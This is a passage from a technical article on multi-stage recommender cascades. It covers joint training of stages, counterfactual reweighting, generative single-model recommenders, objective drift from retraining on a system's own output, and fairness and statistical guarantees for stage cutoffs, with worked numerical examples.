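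Good items don't link the stages in this way. Their loss splits into one term for each stage, so how strongly training raises p1 doesn't depend on p2. When one stage scores a good item too low, the joint loss does encourage the other stages to raise their scores for it, as Wang and colleagues say, but no more than if that stage had scored the item correctly.

The test results suggest that forward correction had only a small effect. With two stages, LCRON's cascade kept almost exactly the same share of good videos as its ranking model would have kept alone. With three, the earlier stages added half a percentage point. They added much more under separate training (6.2 points with three stages), because the separately trained ranking model had trained only on good videos and near misses and was poor at rejecting other videos. Most of LCRON's advantage over separate training therefore came from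 a better ranking model. But retrieval had little opportunity to withhold videos in the two-stage test, because it kept three quarters of them, whereas real retrieval stages remove nearly all.

In the 15-day live test, LCRON raised revenue by 4.10% over full-stage training, already a strong method. The test covered only retrieval and pre-ranking, and an ad counted as good if the ranking stage had selected it. Retrieval could therefore learn to withhold ads that pre-ranking overrated, but not ads that the ranking stage overrated, because those counted as good.

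### Training retrieval on users' responses

Engineers can avoid treating the ranking stage as the truth by training retrieval on how users responded. The difficulty is that past responses came from an older system, which showed some items much more often than the new one would. Gupta, Liao and de Rijke (2025), in *Towards Two-Stage Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, describe how Ma and colleagues dealt with this in 2020. They gave each response a weight:

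```
weight = chance that the new system shows the item
         / chance that the old system showed it
```

The probability in the numerator depends on both stages. Suppose the old system showed a video on 2% of requests. The new retrieval model would pass the video to the ranking model on 60% of requests, and the ranking model would choose it on 10% of those, so users would see it on 6% of requests. Each click on the video therefore counts three times (6% divided by 2%). If engineers ignored the ranking model, they would use 60% instead of 6% and count each click 30 times. The method can't learn about items that the old system had no chance of showing, because those items have no responses to reweight.

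Ma and colleagues trained only the retrieval model and kept the ranking model fixed. Gupta and colleagues argue that a fixed ranking model may do worse once retrieval changes, because it receives candidates unlike those it learned from. They updated the two models alternately and compared this with training them independently, using simulated clicks on real search data. Joint training improved ranking quality in all nine settings, by 0.008 to 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1. But both stages used the same type of model, so the test doesn't show what happens when the retrieval model is much weaker.

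A response also has to improve the right part of the candidate list. Suppose retrieval passes on items A, B and C, and the user likes A. The method of Ma and colleagues makes the whole list more likely, including C, which the user never saw. The useful signal emerges only when averaged over very many lists, and the number of possible lists grows exponentially with their length. *Credit-assigned Policy Gradient for Early Stage Retrieval in Two-stage Ranking* (Kiyohara, Curmei and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives credit only to A, by raising its chance of being on any list. In the paper's tests, training was faster and more stable, especially with long candidate lists.

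This simpler method relies on a reasonably good ranking model. Suppose users respond well to item A 60% of the time and to item B 30% of the time. If the ranking model shows B three times as often as A when each is a candidate, B gets more credit (3 × 0.3 = 0.9, against 0.6 for A), and retrieval may learn to prefer the worse item. Kiyohara and colleagues prove that retrieval learns to select the better item if the ranking model favours the worse one by less than the ratio of the two response rates, which here is two to one. The simplification also discards information about which other candidates were on the list, which retrieval could have used to learn that an overrated item was crowding out a better one.

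### Joint training at Kuaishou

In *UniRec*, Kong and colleagues jointly trained a different part of the cascade, the fusion step at both pre-ranking and ranking, which combines predictions of clicks, likes and viewing time into a score. They left the models that make those predictions unchanged.

Copying the ranking formula's weights into pre-ranking may not bring the two stages' orders as close as possible, because their predictions differ in quality and the same weights therefore have different effects. For example, if pre-ranking's like predictions were mostly noise, giving them less weight would bring its order closer to the ranking stage's. Kong and colleagues tested copied weights with their example formula for clicks, likes and long views. They kept pre-ranking's click weight equal to the ranking formula's and tried every pair of values from 0 to 5 for the other two, in steps of 0.1,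 on 10,000 requests. The ranking formula's own weights did not produce the most consistent order.

UniRec replaces both formulas with small neural networks that share their first layer. Each network learns to order pairs of videos by which one the predictions favour and, for videos that users saw, by which one got the better response. For videos that reached the ranking stage, the pre-ranking network also learns the ranking network's order, but not its scores or formula.

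UniRec was compared on RecFlow with methods that train one stage or both. In the table, ranking quality is the chance that the ranking stage places a video that got a good response above one that didn't.

| Method | Stages trained | Ranking quality | Kendall's tau | Share of ranking's top ten passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | both | 0.611 | 0.48 | 98.1% |
| EMER | ranking only | 0.616 | −0.04 | 85.7% |
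| COPR | pre-ranking only | 0.609 | 0.52 | 99.1% |
| UniRec | both | 0.633 | 0.60 | 99.3% |

UniRec had a much higher tau than COPR, which trains pre-ranking to imitate the ranking stage's order. But pre-ranking kept almost the same share of the ranking stage's top ten in both, because it had 50 places for them. Most of the extra agreement was therefore about the order of the videos, which the ranking stage decides again. EMER had the second-highest ranking quality even though its two stages hardly agreed, so the improvement in quality may not have come from greater agreement.

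Tests on Kuaishou's production data also suggest that a little alignment is enough. When Kong and colleagues removed the part of the loss that trains pre-ranking to match the ranking network's order, ranking quality fell only from 0.785 to 0.784. When they made that part five times as strong, it fell to 0.769. They explain that strong alignment makes pre-ranking follow the ranking stage to the detriment of its own objective. The harm probably reached the ranking network through the shared layer. Separating the first layers lowered ranking quality less, to 0.780.

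### How joint training can favour long videos

Joint training also made the system show more long videos. Because long videos tend to earn more watch time, a network can reduce its training loss by scoring them all higher, without learning which ones people prefer. When both stages learn this shortcut, pre-ranking sends more long videos to a ranking stage that also overrates them.

Kong and colleagues correct for this by grouping videos of similar length. They give each video a reward between −1 and 1, based on how often the predictions favour it over other videos, then subtract its group's average reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. In this made-up example, each group's standard deviation is 0.2.

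| Video | Reward | Average for its group | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long video A | 0.7 | 0.5 | +1 |
| Long video B | 0.3 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Short video C | 0.1 | −0.1 | +1 |
| Short video D | −0.3 | −0.1 | −1 |

B has a higher reward than C before the correction but a lower one afterwards, because B is poor for a long video and C is good for a short one. An extra loss then trains each network to match the corrected rewards within each group. Raising the scores of all long videos by the same amount doesn't reduce this loss, but ordering them better does.

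Without the correction, the ranking stage selected 25.0% more videos of at least 300 seconds than Kuaishou's existing system did, compared with 3.2% more with the correction. The correction also improved ranking quality slightly. Kong and colleagues attribute the drift to joint training, but UniRec differed from the existing system in other ways too, and they don't report the drift for the same networks trained separately.

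The correction only measures drift from the existing system, which may already have shown too many long videos. It also requires engineers to have identified the bias and be able to measure it, as they can with length. Among videos of the same length, one that holds people's attention without satisfying them can still get the highest reward.

The live test replaced the fusion step at both stages for 5% of Kuaishou's traffic and ran for nine weeks. In the final week, time in the app was 0.616% higher, likes 2.4% higher and follows 1.6% higher, alongside the 0.675% rise in watch time. Time in the app rose early in the test and stayed up, so the gain wasn't a short-lived response to novelty.

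These results show that joint training can narrow the gap between the stages and the system metric. The 25% increase in long videos shows how it can also move the system's output further from true value. Suppose a feed shows two of three videos: a padded video with a value of 2 that gets nine minutes of watch time, a documentary with a value of 8 that gets eight minutes, and a tutorial with a value of 7 that gets three minutes. If pre-ranking was trained on clicks and happens to remove the padded video, the feed gets 11 minutes of watch time and has a total value of 15. If engineers then train both stages for watch time, the padded video replaces the tutorial. Watch time rises to the maximum of 17 minutes, but total value falls to 10. The old pre-ranking model's poor prediction of watch time had kept out a low-value video that the metric favored.

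### Replacing the cascade with one model

Some platforms have gone further and replaced the separate stages with one model. In *OneRec*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that cascades are limited because engineers optimise each stage separately and the candidates a stage receives restrict how well it can perform. They describe a model at Kuaishou that generates a list of videos directly, much as a language model generates text.

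The model needs a vocabulary of videos instead of words. The engineers sort the videos into groups of equal size, based on numerical descriptions of their content and of how users interact with them. A video's first code is the number of its group. The engineers then sort the videos again by how each differs from the centre of its group, which gives the second code, and so on. The model reads the codes of videos that the user has watched or liked, and generates codes for a session of about five to ten new videos.

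This process still narrows the catalogue in steps. The model uses beam search, which keeps only the most promising partial sequences after each code. If the search kept 50 of 1,000 possible first codes, it would rule out 95% of the catalogue at the first step, and no later step could bring those videos back. But one network makes all these choices, and engineers train it on complete sessions.

In a live test on Kuaishou's main feed, Deng and colleagues found that OneRec raised watch time by 1.6%. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) reports that OneRec cost 10.6% as much to run as the cascade, partly because it didn't have to pass data between stages. If a single model is that much less expensive, the original reason for using a cascade may no longer apply to every platform.

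Another survey, *GR-LLMs* (2025), says the main advantage of such models is that they avoid "error propagation and objective misalignment" between the parts of a pipeline. Merging the stages into one model does prevent them from being trained on different objectives, but engineers still have to build the model's objective from measurable behaviour.

### Which proxies remain

OneRec has two layers of proxies. Deng and colleagues first train it on sessions they consider high-quality, based on criteria such as whether the user watched at least five videos, spent more than a set amount of time, or liked, saved or shared something. They then have OneRec generate several sessions for the same user, score them with a reward model, and train OneRec to prefer the highest-scoring session to the lowest-scoring one. They use a reward model because a real user sees only one list per request and can't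 compare it with the alternatives.

Later systems get their rewards from different sources, as *Gryphon-v2* (2026) and *OneSearch-V2* (2026) describe.

| System | Main source of the reward |
|---|---|
| OneRec | a learned model of users' preferences |
| OneRec-V2 | users' actual responses, such as watch time adjusted for video length |
| OxygenREC | a ranking model |
| OneSearch-V2 | users' actual behaviour in search |

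In OxygenREC, a ranking model no longer has to filter candidates for each request, but its errors can still influence the recommendations because it supplies the training reward. *OneSearch-V2* argues that separately trained reward models overfit to a narrow part of the historical logs, and that recommenders can exploit the reward models' mistakes. Using people's actual behaviour as the reward removes the errors in predicting that behaviour, but not the difference between what people do and what they value. OneRec-V2's adjustment for length addresses one known part of that difference. According to *ReAlign* (2026), the advertising system GR4AD trains for the quality of its whole ranking instead of short-term clicks alone, but this still requires a measure of which ads are good.

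*GenRec* (2026) measured the effect of a recommender exploiting its reward. Reinforcement learning raised the reward of the model's first recommendation by 18%. Without one component of the training method, the reward rose slightly further, but the hit rate among the top 50 recommendations fell substantially. The recommender had learned to satisfy the reward model's requirement that codes correspond to real items, at the expense of overall quality.

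A later stage with different errors might have removed some of those poor recommendations, but a single model has no later stage. The researchers found the problem because they also measured the hit rate, which the reward did not capture.

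## How a cascade drifts when it learns from its own output

Whether a platform ranks with one model or several, it keeps retraining after launch on users' responses to its own recommendations. Users can respond only to what the last stage showed them, and the retrained stages choose what they see next. An item that retrieval removes gets no clicks, so the next day's data contain nothing that would restore it.

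This loop can cause objective drift, in which retraining or retuning the stages gradually changes what the cascade selects for, without anyone choosing that change. For example, a feed designed to find videos people like might, after a year, mostly find comedies people like.

### Three rounds of retraining by hand

Suppose a large pool has equal numbers of comedies and tutorials, and users like half the videos they see of each type. Pre-ranking starts unbiased, but the ranking model scores comedies 20% higher than tutorials. Each stage gives each type a share of its places in proportion to the type's number of candidates multiplied by their score.

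Every night, engineers retrain both models on that day's logs. A model's new score for a type of video is the number of videos of that type that users liked, divided by the number that the model scored. Videos that nobody saw count as not liked.

| | Pre-ranking's score for comedies, relative to tutorials | Comedies among survivors | Ranking's score for comedies, relative to tutorials | Comedies in the feed |
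|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 1.00 | 50.0% | 1.20 | 54.5% |
| After one round | 1.20 | 54.5% | 1.20 | 59.0% |
| After two rounds | 1.44 | 59.0% | 1.20 | 63.3% |
| After three rounds | 1.73 | 63.3% | 1.20 | 67.5% |

On the first day, the feed has 1.2 comedies for every tutorial, so users like 1.2 times as many comedies as tutorials. Pre-ranking scored equal numbers of both, so it learns to score comedies 1.2 times as high. On the second day it passes on 1.2 comedies per tutorial, and the ranking model raises the ratio to 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. The ranking model's own bias stays at 1.44/1.2 = 1.2, because it now receives more comedies as well as showing more.

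After ten rounds, comedies would fill 88% of the feed. Engineers who checked only the ranking model would find it no more biased than at the start. All the drift is in pre-ranking, which started unbiased and learned the ranking model's choices as though they were users' preferences.

The drift comes from counting unseen videos as failures. If engineers trained only on videos that users saw, both models would learn that users like half of each type, and the bias would disappear after one round. This fix works only if users keep seeing both types. If the ranking model scored videos by type alone and applied a strict cut-off, comedies would fill the feed on the first day. Tutorials would then get no responses, and their low score would never change. Recalibrating ad scores on auction winners is similarly circular because the scores determine which ads supply the data.

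### Why the earliest stages have the least suitable data

Training only on items that users saw has a cost of its own, sample selection bias. Engineers want a stage to be accurate on everything it scores, but they can measure its errors only on items with responses:

```
what matters         = average error over all items the stage scores
what training lowers = average error over the items users saw
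```

The two averages can differ greatly if the items users saw are unlike the rest. A model may predict responses to popular comedies well and be badly wrong about lectures, which it has rarely trained on. Collecting more responses to the same kinds of items doesn't help.

The mismatch is larger in earlier stages. A request at Kuaishou produces at most six videos with responses. For each of those six, the ranking model scores about 83 candidates, coarse ranking 500 and pre-ranking more than 1,300. The ranking model's candidates also resemble the videos users saw more closely than earlier stages' candidates do, because they have passed most of the same filters. *DUET* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds that pre-ranking models are too simple to extrapolate well to unfamiliar items.

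Retrieval has the largest pool, but engineers usually train it to separate videos users liked from random ones. Random videos represent the pool better, though training on them counts unseen videos as bad, as in the worked example.

Reweighting past responses, as Ma and colleagues did to train retrieval, can correct part of this bias, but not for videos that retrieval always removes.

### What RecFlow's records of removed videos show

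Li and colleagues built RecFlow (ICLR 2025) so that outside researchers could examine what each stage removes. They followed 42,000 Kuaishou users for 37 days in early 2024 and collected 1.9 billion stage-level records, including 38 million records of videos shown. Nearly 89% of the 82 million different videos in the logs never reached any of these users.

They used the data to train a coarse-ranking model. When they added ten unshown videos from each stage as bad examples, recall in the top 100 rose from 0.271 to 0.455. Two other methods trained the model to rank videos. One ranked videos that users had watched properly above all others, and the other, the full-stage method of Zheng and colleagues, ranked videos by how far they had got through the cascade.

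| Training method | Recall in the top 100 | Accuracy on videos users saw |
|---|---|---|
| Only videos users saw | 0.271 | 0.718 |
| Properly watched videos above all others | 0.457 | 0.554 |
| Ordered by how far each video got | 0.475 | 0.473 |

The last column gives the chance that the model scores a properly watched video above one that the user saw but didn't watch properly. Random scoring would give 0.5.

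Li and colleagues attribute the higher recall to training data that better match what the model has to score. But the logs record zero feedback for every unshown video, so a model can achieve high recall by recognising what the existing cascade tends to show. The hit rate on Taobao's search purchases has the same flaw. The full-stage model probably did this to some extent, because it had the highest recall but was slightly worse than chance at telling which of the videos shown had appealed to users. Li and colleagues say Kuaishou has deployed some of their methods with consistent gains, but they give no figures.

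They also suspect that some unshown videos were good. Adding ten videos that the ranking model had ranked low raised recall to 0.454, but adding its top ten raised recall only to 0.290. Using re-ranking's top ten videos as bad examples also hurt retrieval, cutting its recall in the top 100 from 0.46% to 0.22%. Users might have liked many of these videos if they had seen them.

### Labels that come from the cascade itself

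Engineers can estimate how users would have responded to unshown items instead of treating them all as bad. The ranking model can supply these estimates, but it too learned from items that users saw. Taobao's search engineers found that copying its estimates for unshown items lowered sales.

*An Empirical Study of Selection Bias in Pinterest Ads Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of using such labels. Pinterest's retrieval model selects a couple of thousand ads from millions. The existing version learned to reproduce the ranking model's predictions for ads that had reached the auction. To cover the ads that retrieval normally rejects, the researchers sampled 6,000 eligible ads for each of 100,000 requests a day and scored them with the ranking model.

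| Source of labels | Accuracy on ads users saw | Change in rate of long clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking model's predictions for auction ads (existing version) | 0.895 | – |
| Users' clicks on ads they saw | 0.895 | −12.7% |
| Ranking model's predictions for sampled ads | 0.841 | −4.8% |
| Ranking model's confident predictions for sampled ads | 0.844 | +5.1% |

A long click is one that keeps the user on the advertiser's page for 30 seconds. The model trained on users' clicks was as accurate as the existing model on ads that users saw, but did much worse in the live system, where it had to score millions of ads that users had not seen.

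The most successful method in the table labels high predictions "yes" and low ones "no", and discards those in between. This removes many unreliable labels, but the remaining ones still come from the ranking model. If that model is confidently wrong about a type of ad, retrieval learns the same mistake.

Another version, trained on both the auction ads and the sampled ones, raised the rate of long clicks by 30.8%. It also changed which ads people saw. Ads meant to produce purchases and other actions on a website appeared 13.0% more often. Brand-awareness ads appeared 2.1% less often, and ads meant to bring visitors to a site appeared about 5% less often. Users saved ads 13.9% more often but also hid them 4.8% more often.

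Nobody had decided to favour one type of ad. Wang and colleagues suggest that the ranking model's labels may favour it, since such ads aim to keep people on a website. The measurements show that a change in training altered what the cascade selected for, though this was a single change, not repeated retraining. The researchers noticed the effect because they split the results by type of ad, and they considered the version in the table better balanced.

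Tong, Chen and colleagues (2026) take still more labels from the cascade in *Not All Candidates are Created Equal*. Their pre-ranking model for Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, learns to score clicked items above four other kinds of item: those that users saw but didn't click, those the ranking model ranked low, those pre-ranking itself ranked low, and random items from retrieval.

When these kinds were mixed under a common training loss, the items that users saw but didn't click affected the model about 18 times as strongly as the random items, so it learned little from those easier examples. Tong and colleagues therefore calculate a separate loss for each kind. They also use a small model to score every candidate and a larger one to re-score the best 550.

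In a live test, the new system raised time spent in the app by 0.4% and the number of days users were active by 0.05%, while using 6% less processor time. Toutiao has used it for nine months. But if the ranking model or the old pre-ranking model underrates a type of article, the new model is trained on those articles as examples of bad ones, which can bring back the errors of both stages, much as in the worked example.

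### Labels from other models

At Kuaishou, Xiao and colleagues train two pre-ranking models without using the ranking model's labels. The two have the same design but different random starting values. Both learn from users' responses to the videos shown to them. For unshown videos, each model learns from the other's predictions, so one may correct the other's mistakes. A penalty keeps their predictions from moving too far apart. Only the better model then runs in the live system.

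In a two-week test on Kuaishou's main app, watch time rose by 0.195% and time in the app by 0.147%. Measures of how many new topics users encountered also rose slightly. The new model also scores candidates as a set instead of one at a time, which may account for some of the gain. In tests on past data, removing either change made the predictions worse.

The two models learn from responses to the same videos, and neither can correct an error they share. If the ranking model has kept lectures out of the feed, neither model has training data showing that people would like them. The reward-model ensembles described earlier had the same weakness.

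In *Generative Pseudo-Labeling for Pre-Ranking with LLMs*, Bi, Niu and colleagues (2026) use product content to fill in the missing labels for Taobao's homepage feed. They first convert each product's text and images into a short series of codes. A small language model reads the codes of products that a user clicked or bought and predicts which products might interest the user next. An unshown product gets a high label if its content closely resembles that of any predicted product. The label counts for less when the language model's predictions are inconsistent, uncertain or unlike the user's past choices.

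These labels don't come from the ranking model either, but they still depend on the cascade, because the language model learned from clicks and purchases, which depend on what people had seen. To limit this effect, Bi and colleagues reduce the influence of the most popular products in its training data. When they checked the labels on products that users had seen, the labels placed a clicked product above an unclicked one only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A model trained on these labels alone did much worse than one that also used real responses.

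In a two-week live test, the new model raised the click rate by 3.07% and the time users spent by 2.16%. The ten most common categories filled 45.9% of its recommendations, down from 70.8% under the old model. The click rate rose most for products that had previously received few views. This suggests that the old system had concentrated on a few categories more than users wanted, as one would expect after objective drift. But the test doesn't show how that concentration arose, and it might have been there from the beginning.

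### When exploration fails in two stages

These methods all estimate how users would have responded. A system can instead observe real responses by exploring, which means deliberately showing some items whose rewards are uncertain. LinUCB, one common method, ranks each item by its predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the item collects responses. In a single-stage system this is close to the best possible method, and the average regret per request shrinks towards zero.

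Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2020) show in *Exploration in two-stage recommender systems* that exploration can fail when each stage explores separately. Their example has three items with average rewards of 1/2, 1/4 and 3/4. Nominator 1 can propose only item 1, while nominator 2 chooses between items 2 and 3. The ranker already has enough data to know all three rewards, but the nominators start with no data.

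1. Nominator 2 proposes item 2 because it is uncertain about it.
2. The ranker knows that item 1 is better and shows that instead.
3. Nominator 2 gets no response to item 2, so its uncertainty doesn't shrink.
4. On the next request, it proposes item 2 again.

If nominator 2 proposes item 3, the ranker shows it and users respond well. But these responses reduce the bonus for item 3, while the bonus for item 2 stays large, so the nominator soon returns to item 2. Each time it proposes item 2, the system earns 1/2 instead of 3/4. Total regret therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of requests, reaching nearly 250,000 after a million, even though the ranker always shows the better of the two proposals.

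Hron and colleagues fix this by synchronising the stages. When a nominator is less certain than the ranker about an item it has proposed, it copies the ranker's estimate and certainty for that item. Nominator 2 then learns after one proposal that item 2 is worth only 1/4 and switches to item 3. In this example, once each nominator has proposed each of its items, the system behaves like a single-stage one.

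They confirmed this in simulations of the same example. Giving the ranker more data in advance made the unsynchronised system worse and the synchronised one better. These were toy problems, and in both versions the ranker's initial estimates were close to the truth. If the ranker were confidently wrong about item 3, synchronising would copy that error to the nominator, and users might not see the item for a long time.

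### How much evidence there is for drift

Researchers have simulated the feedback loop over many rounds in simpler recommenders. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed preferences and added ten new items at every step. They compared recommenders trained once with ones retrained at every step on users' latest choices.

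Repeated retraining made users' choices more alike without making the users better off. *T-RECS* (2021), a paper on a simulation tool that recreates the study, notes that choices became more similar than if everyone had received the items that suited them best. Users who got less value tended to be those whose choices had become most like other people's.

In the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, the system drifts while people's preferences stay the same. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) studies a case where preferences change too. A simulated user's interest in an item rises with each click and falls each time the user ignores it. Recommenders that knew users' interests exactly drove those interests to extremes fastest, and random recommendations did so most slowly.

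Exploration usually slowed drift, but it could speed it up by revealing the items whose appeal grew fastest. A steady supply of new items can prevent extremes if the system also limits how often it repeats each one. In this model, better predictions don't prevent drift, because what people want also changes. But the simulation assumes that clicking on something increases a person's interest in it, so it can't show how often this happens in practice.

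Jiang and colleagues review field studies with conflicting results. On the film site MovieLens, both the recommendations and the films people chose became less varied over time. On Facebook, users' own choices did more than the algorithm to limit the political views they saw, and several studies of online news found evidence against echo chambers. None of these studies separated the effects of early and late ranking stages.

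Pinterest's tests and the RecFlow data support the individual steps of the loop. The evidence that errors build up across several stages over many rounds of retraining is weaker, and comes mainly from simulations and reasoning like that in the worked example.

Short live tests are poorly suited to detecting this drift. The tests at Kuaishou and Taobao lasted two weeks and compared a new model with the existing system over the same period. If both were drifting in the same direction at the same rate, the comparison would show no difference. The tests also mainly measured engagement, which could rise as a feed drifts away from what people value.

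A more direct test would compare a regularly retrained cascade with a frozen copy over many months, record which types of item each stage removes, and measure value by something other than clicks or watch time. RecFlow includes records of removed items, but it covers only 37 days and has no frozen copy.

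## What tests of single stages can certify about the whole

Engineers usually test a new model on past data before using it in a live cascade. *Bridging the Gap* (sysdesign-wiki, 2026), a summary of a post by Pinterest's engineers, describes a new pre-ranking model for ads that predicted conversions, such as purchases that follow an ad. The model's error on past data was 20 to 45% lower than the existing model's, but in live tests the amount that advertisers paid per conversion stayed the same or got slightly worse. In *How to investigate the online vs offline performance for DNN models*, Song, Miao and Kumar (2024) call such gaps between results on past data and live results common across the industry and report one in DoorDash's ad-ranking models.

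Pinterest's engineers ruled out several explanations. The new model still had the lower error when they recalculated error on three kinds of log, and its servers didn't time out more often. Raising the new model's share of traffic from about 20% to 70% made no difference either, so the problem wasn't that the old model still chose most of the ads.

They found that the live system wasn't running quite the model they had tested, a two-tower model that compares an embedding (a list of numbers) for the user with one for each ad. In training, the ad embeddings drew on inputs such as how many people had visited the advertiser's site in the past 1, 7, 30 and 90 days, but the system that computed them for live use had never received these inputs. The live system also compared user embeddings from one version of the model with ad embeddings from older versions, because rebuilding a large index could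 take days. This version mismatch did little harm to simple models but noticeably more to complex ones.

Adding the missing inputs reduced the live error. But even accurate predictions could fail to lower advertisers' costs, because the rest of the funnel limited the possible gain. If pre-ranking already passes on 98% of the ads that would win the auction, a perfect model can add only about 2% more winners. Several new versions had much lower error on past data, but only one or two did clearly better in live tests, and those were the ones that had raised recall. Sysdesign-wiki gives no figures for how much each cause contributed.

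### When every stage passes a test and the cascade fails it

Even a realistic test of each stage may not show how the stages behave together. Researchers on algorithmic fairness have closely studied whether a system made of fair stages is itself fair. A common fairness test checks whether qualified people from two groups have the same chance of passing. The same calculation would work for comparing the chances of good tutorials and good comedies.

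This example uses pass rates from *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018). Group A has 50 strong candidates, who always pass a stage, and 50 weaker ones, who pass half the time. Group B has 100 average candidates, who pass 75% of the time. All 200 count as qualified, and the stages decide independently.

| What the test measures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, on all candidates | 75% | 75% |
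| Stage 2, on all candidates | 75% | 75% |
| Both stages in sequence | 62.5% | 56.25% |
| Stage 2, on stage 1's survivors only | 83.3% | 75% |
| Five such stages in sequence | 51.6% | 23.7% |

Each stage passes the test on its own, but the two-stage cascade fails it. Adding stages widens the gap between the groups, because strong candidates pass every stage while average ones face a new risk of rejection at each. If stage 2 repeated stage 1's decisions, both groups' pass rates would stay at 75%.

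Dwork and Ilvento also consider the opposite case, where a person needs to pass only one of two tests. Group B then has the higher pass rate, 93.75% compared with 87.5%. Dwork and Ilvento regard that failure as partly a technicality, because the second chance brings individuals' chances of passing closer together. A cascade moves those chances further apart, because an average candidate's falls from 75% to 56% while a strong candidate's stays at 100%.

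The fourth row of the table suggests a better test, which is whether each stage treats the groups equally among the candidates who reach it. *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection* (Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues, 2019) shows that if every stage passes this test, the whole pipeline does too, because a group's overall pass rate is the product of its pass rates at each stage. But a pipeline can also treat the groups equally overall when some of its stages don't, and requiring equal treatment at every stage can lower precision, the share of selected people who were good choices. In the paper's experiments, a pipeline that had to be fair only at the end was up to 1.6 times as precise as one that had to be fair at every stage.

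Each stage also has to use the right definition of "qualified". *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) proves that advantages multiply across stages if every stage's fairness is measured among people qualified for the final outcome. But an early stage often has its own standard. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups could do a job well, but 90 in one group and only 60 in the other have a well-written CV. The company interviews everyone with a good CV and hires half of those from each group. Each stage is fair by its own standard, but the company hires 45 people from one group and 30 from the other. Grading a pre-ranking model by the ranking model's choices carries the same risk.

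Comparing only candidates who compete directly can also miss unfairness. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) describes a process that picks one of several teams at random, then gives all its members the top score if it is one particular team and zero if it is any other. Everyone has the same chance of selection, and teammates always get equal scores, yet two equally able people on different teams can have opposite outcomes. More realistically, a company could hurt some employees' chances of promotion by always putting them on teams with stronger colleagues. In a ranking cascade, a video's chance at the last stage likewise depends on which other videos reach that stage.

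Tests of individual models also leave out the formula that combines their predictions. Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues (2024), in *From Models to Systems*, consider a job site where one group of users cares more about attractive-sounding jobs and another about jobs that fit their background. Even if the site predicts clicks and applications equally well for both groups, it has to choose one set of weights for combining those predictions, and ordinary tuning tends to suit the majority. They also show that retrieval can limit fairness even when every later part is fair. *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, a 2026 paper on hiring by groups of language-model agents, measures the difference in pass rates at screening and then among those who got through, and reports these gaps alongside the final one.

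### A guarantee on how many good candidates survive

Some tests of a single stage do come with a mathematical guarantee. Wang, Joachims and Gomez Rodriguez (2022), in *Improving Screening Processes via Calibrated Subset Selection*, show how to set a cut-off so that a shortlist contains enough qualified candidates on average. The method works with any scoring model. It needs n labelled candidates, drawn at random from the same population as the pools that the stage will screen. If each pool has m candidates and the designer wants at least k qualified ones to survive, the rule is

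```
choose the highest cut-off t for which

(number of the n that are qualified and score at least t) / n
        >=  k/m + sqrt( ln(2/a) / (2n) )

Then, with probability at least 1 - a,
average number of qualified candidates per shortlist  >=  k
```

The square root is a safety margin for bad luck in the labelled sample. For pools of 100, a target of five qualified candidates and 90% confidence (a = 0.1), it has these effects:

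| Labelled candidates | Qualified candidates the cut-off must aim for | Shortlist length if half are qualified |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.9 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 6.2 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 5.4 | 11 |
| unlimited | 5 | 10 |

A small sample therefore makes the shortlist longer. A poor model does too, because it needs a lower cut-off to catch enough qualified people. In simulations with US census data, Wang and colleagues found that their method met its guarantee even as they made the model worse, while three methods without a guarantee often shortlisted too few qualified people.

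The margin is too large for retrieval, where good items are rare. Suppose 2,000 of 100 million videos are good and retrieval should send at least 1,000 of them to the next stage. The margin would have to be at most 1 in 100,000, which would require about 15 billion labelled videos. With a formula designed for rare outcomes, the test would require far fewer, but probably still around a million.

The guarantee also covers only the average over many pools. Wang and colleagues prove that even a perfectly calibrated model can't in general guarantee the best shortlist for every pool. Their bound for an individual pool is weak when the target is small. A cut-off that guarantees an average of 50 qualified candidates ensures at least 34 in a given pool with 80% confidence, but one that guarantees an average of five doesn't ensure even one. When the model became less accurate for a minority group,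 shortlists still met the overall target but with fewer and fewer minority candidates, so the researchers developed a version with a separate target for each group.

The guarantee holds only while the candidate population stays the same. Suppose the labelled sample had 6.2 qualified candidates per 100 above the cut-off, and new kinds of candidate then arrive whose strengths the model doesn't recognise. If this halves the number of qualified candidates above the cut-off, shortlists will average 3.1 instead of the promised five, and the method will not detect the change. In a cascade, engineers cause such shifts themselves whenever they retrain retrieval, because pre-ranking then receives different candidates and its cut-off needs a new labelled sample.

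### A guarantee for two stages together

Xu, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Two-stage Risk Control with Application to Ranked Retrieval*, set the cut-offs of retrieval and ranking jointly. They use conformal risk control, a method that limits the average of some loss on new cases without assuming any particular distribution of the data. Each stage has its own loss and limit:

```
L1 = share of a query's relevant documents that retrieval misses
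L2 = share of its more relevant documents missing after both stages,
     with the most relevant counting most

goal:  average L1 <= a1   and   average L2 <= a2
```

For retrieval, the method takes n labelled queries and finds the strictest cut-off at which the L1 losses total no more than (n + 1) × a1 − 1. This amounts to assuming that the next query will have the worst possible loss, 1. With 99 queries and a limit a1 of 10%, the losses may total 9, an average of 9.1%. The retrieval cut-off must also be loose enough that ranking could meet its own limit by keeping everything it receives. The method then sets the ranking cut-off with the same kind of calculation, using L2.

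The retrieval guarantee holds with any number of labelled queries above a small minimum, but the ranking guarantee holds only as that number grows, because the same data determine both cut-offs. Using separate data for each stage guarantees both with limited data, but requires knowing in advance a retrieval cut-off that lets ranking meet its limit on every query. A third version uses statistical tests to find pairs of cut-offs that all meet both limits with a chosen probability.

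The table shows results on a public collection of web searches, with both limits at 10%.

| Version | Missed by retrieval | Loss after ranking | Documents returned | Recall of more relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same data for both stages | 0.7% | 9.8% | 68 | 95.4% |
| Separate data | 9.9% | 9.7% | 77 | 92.8% |
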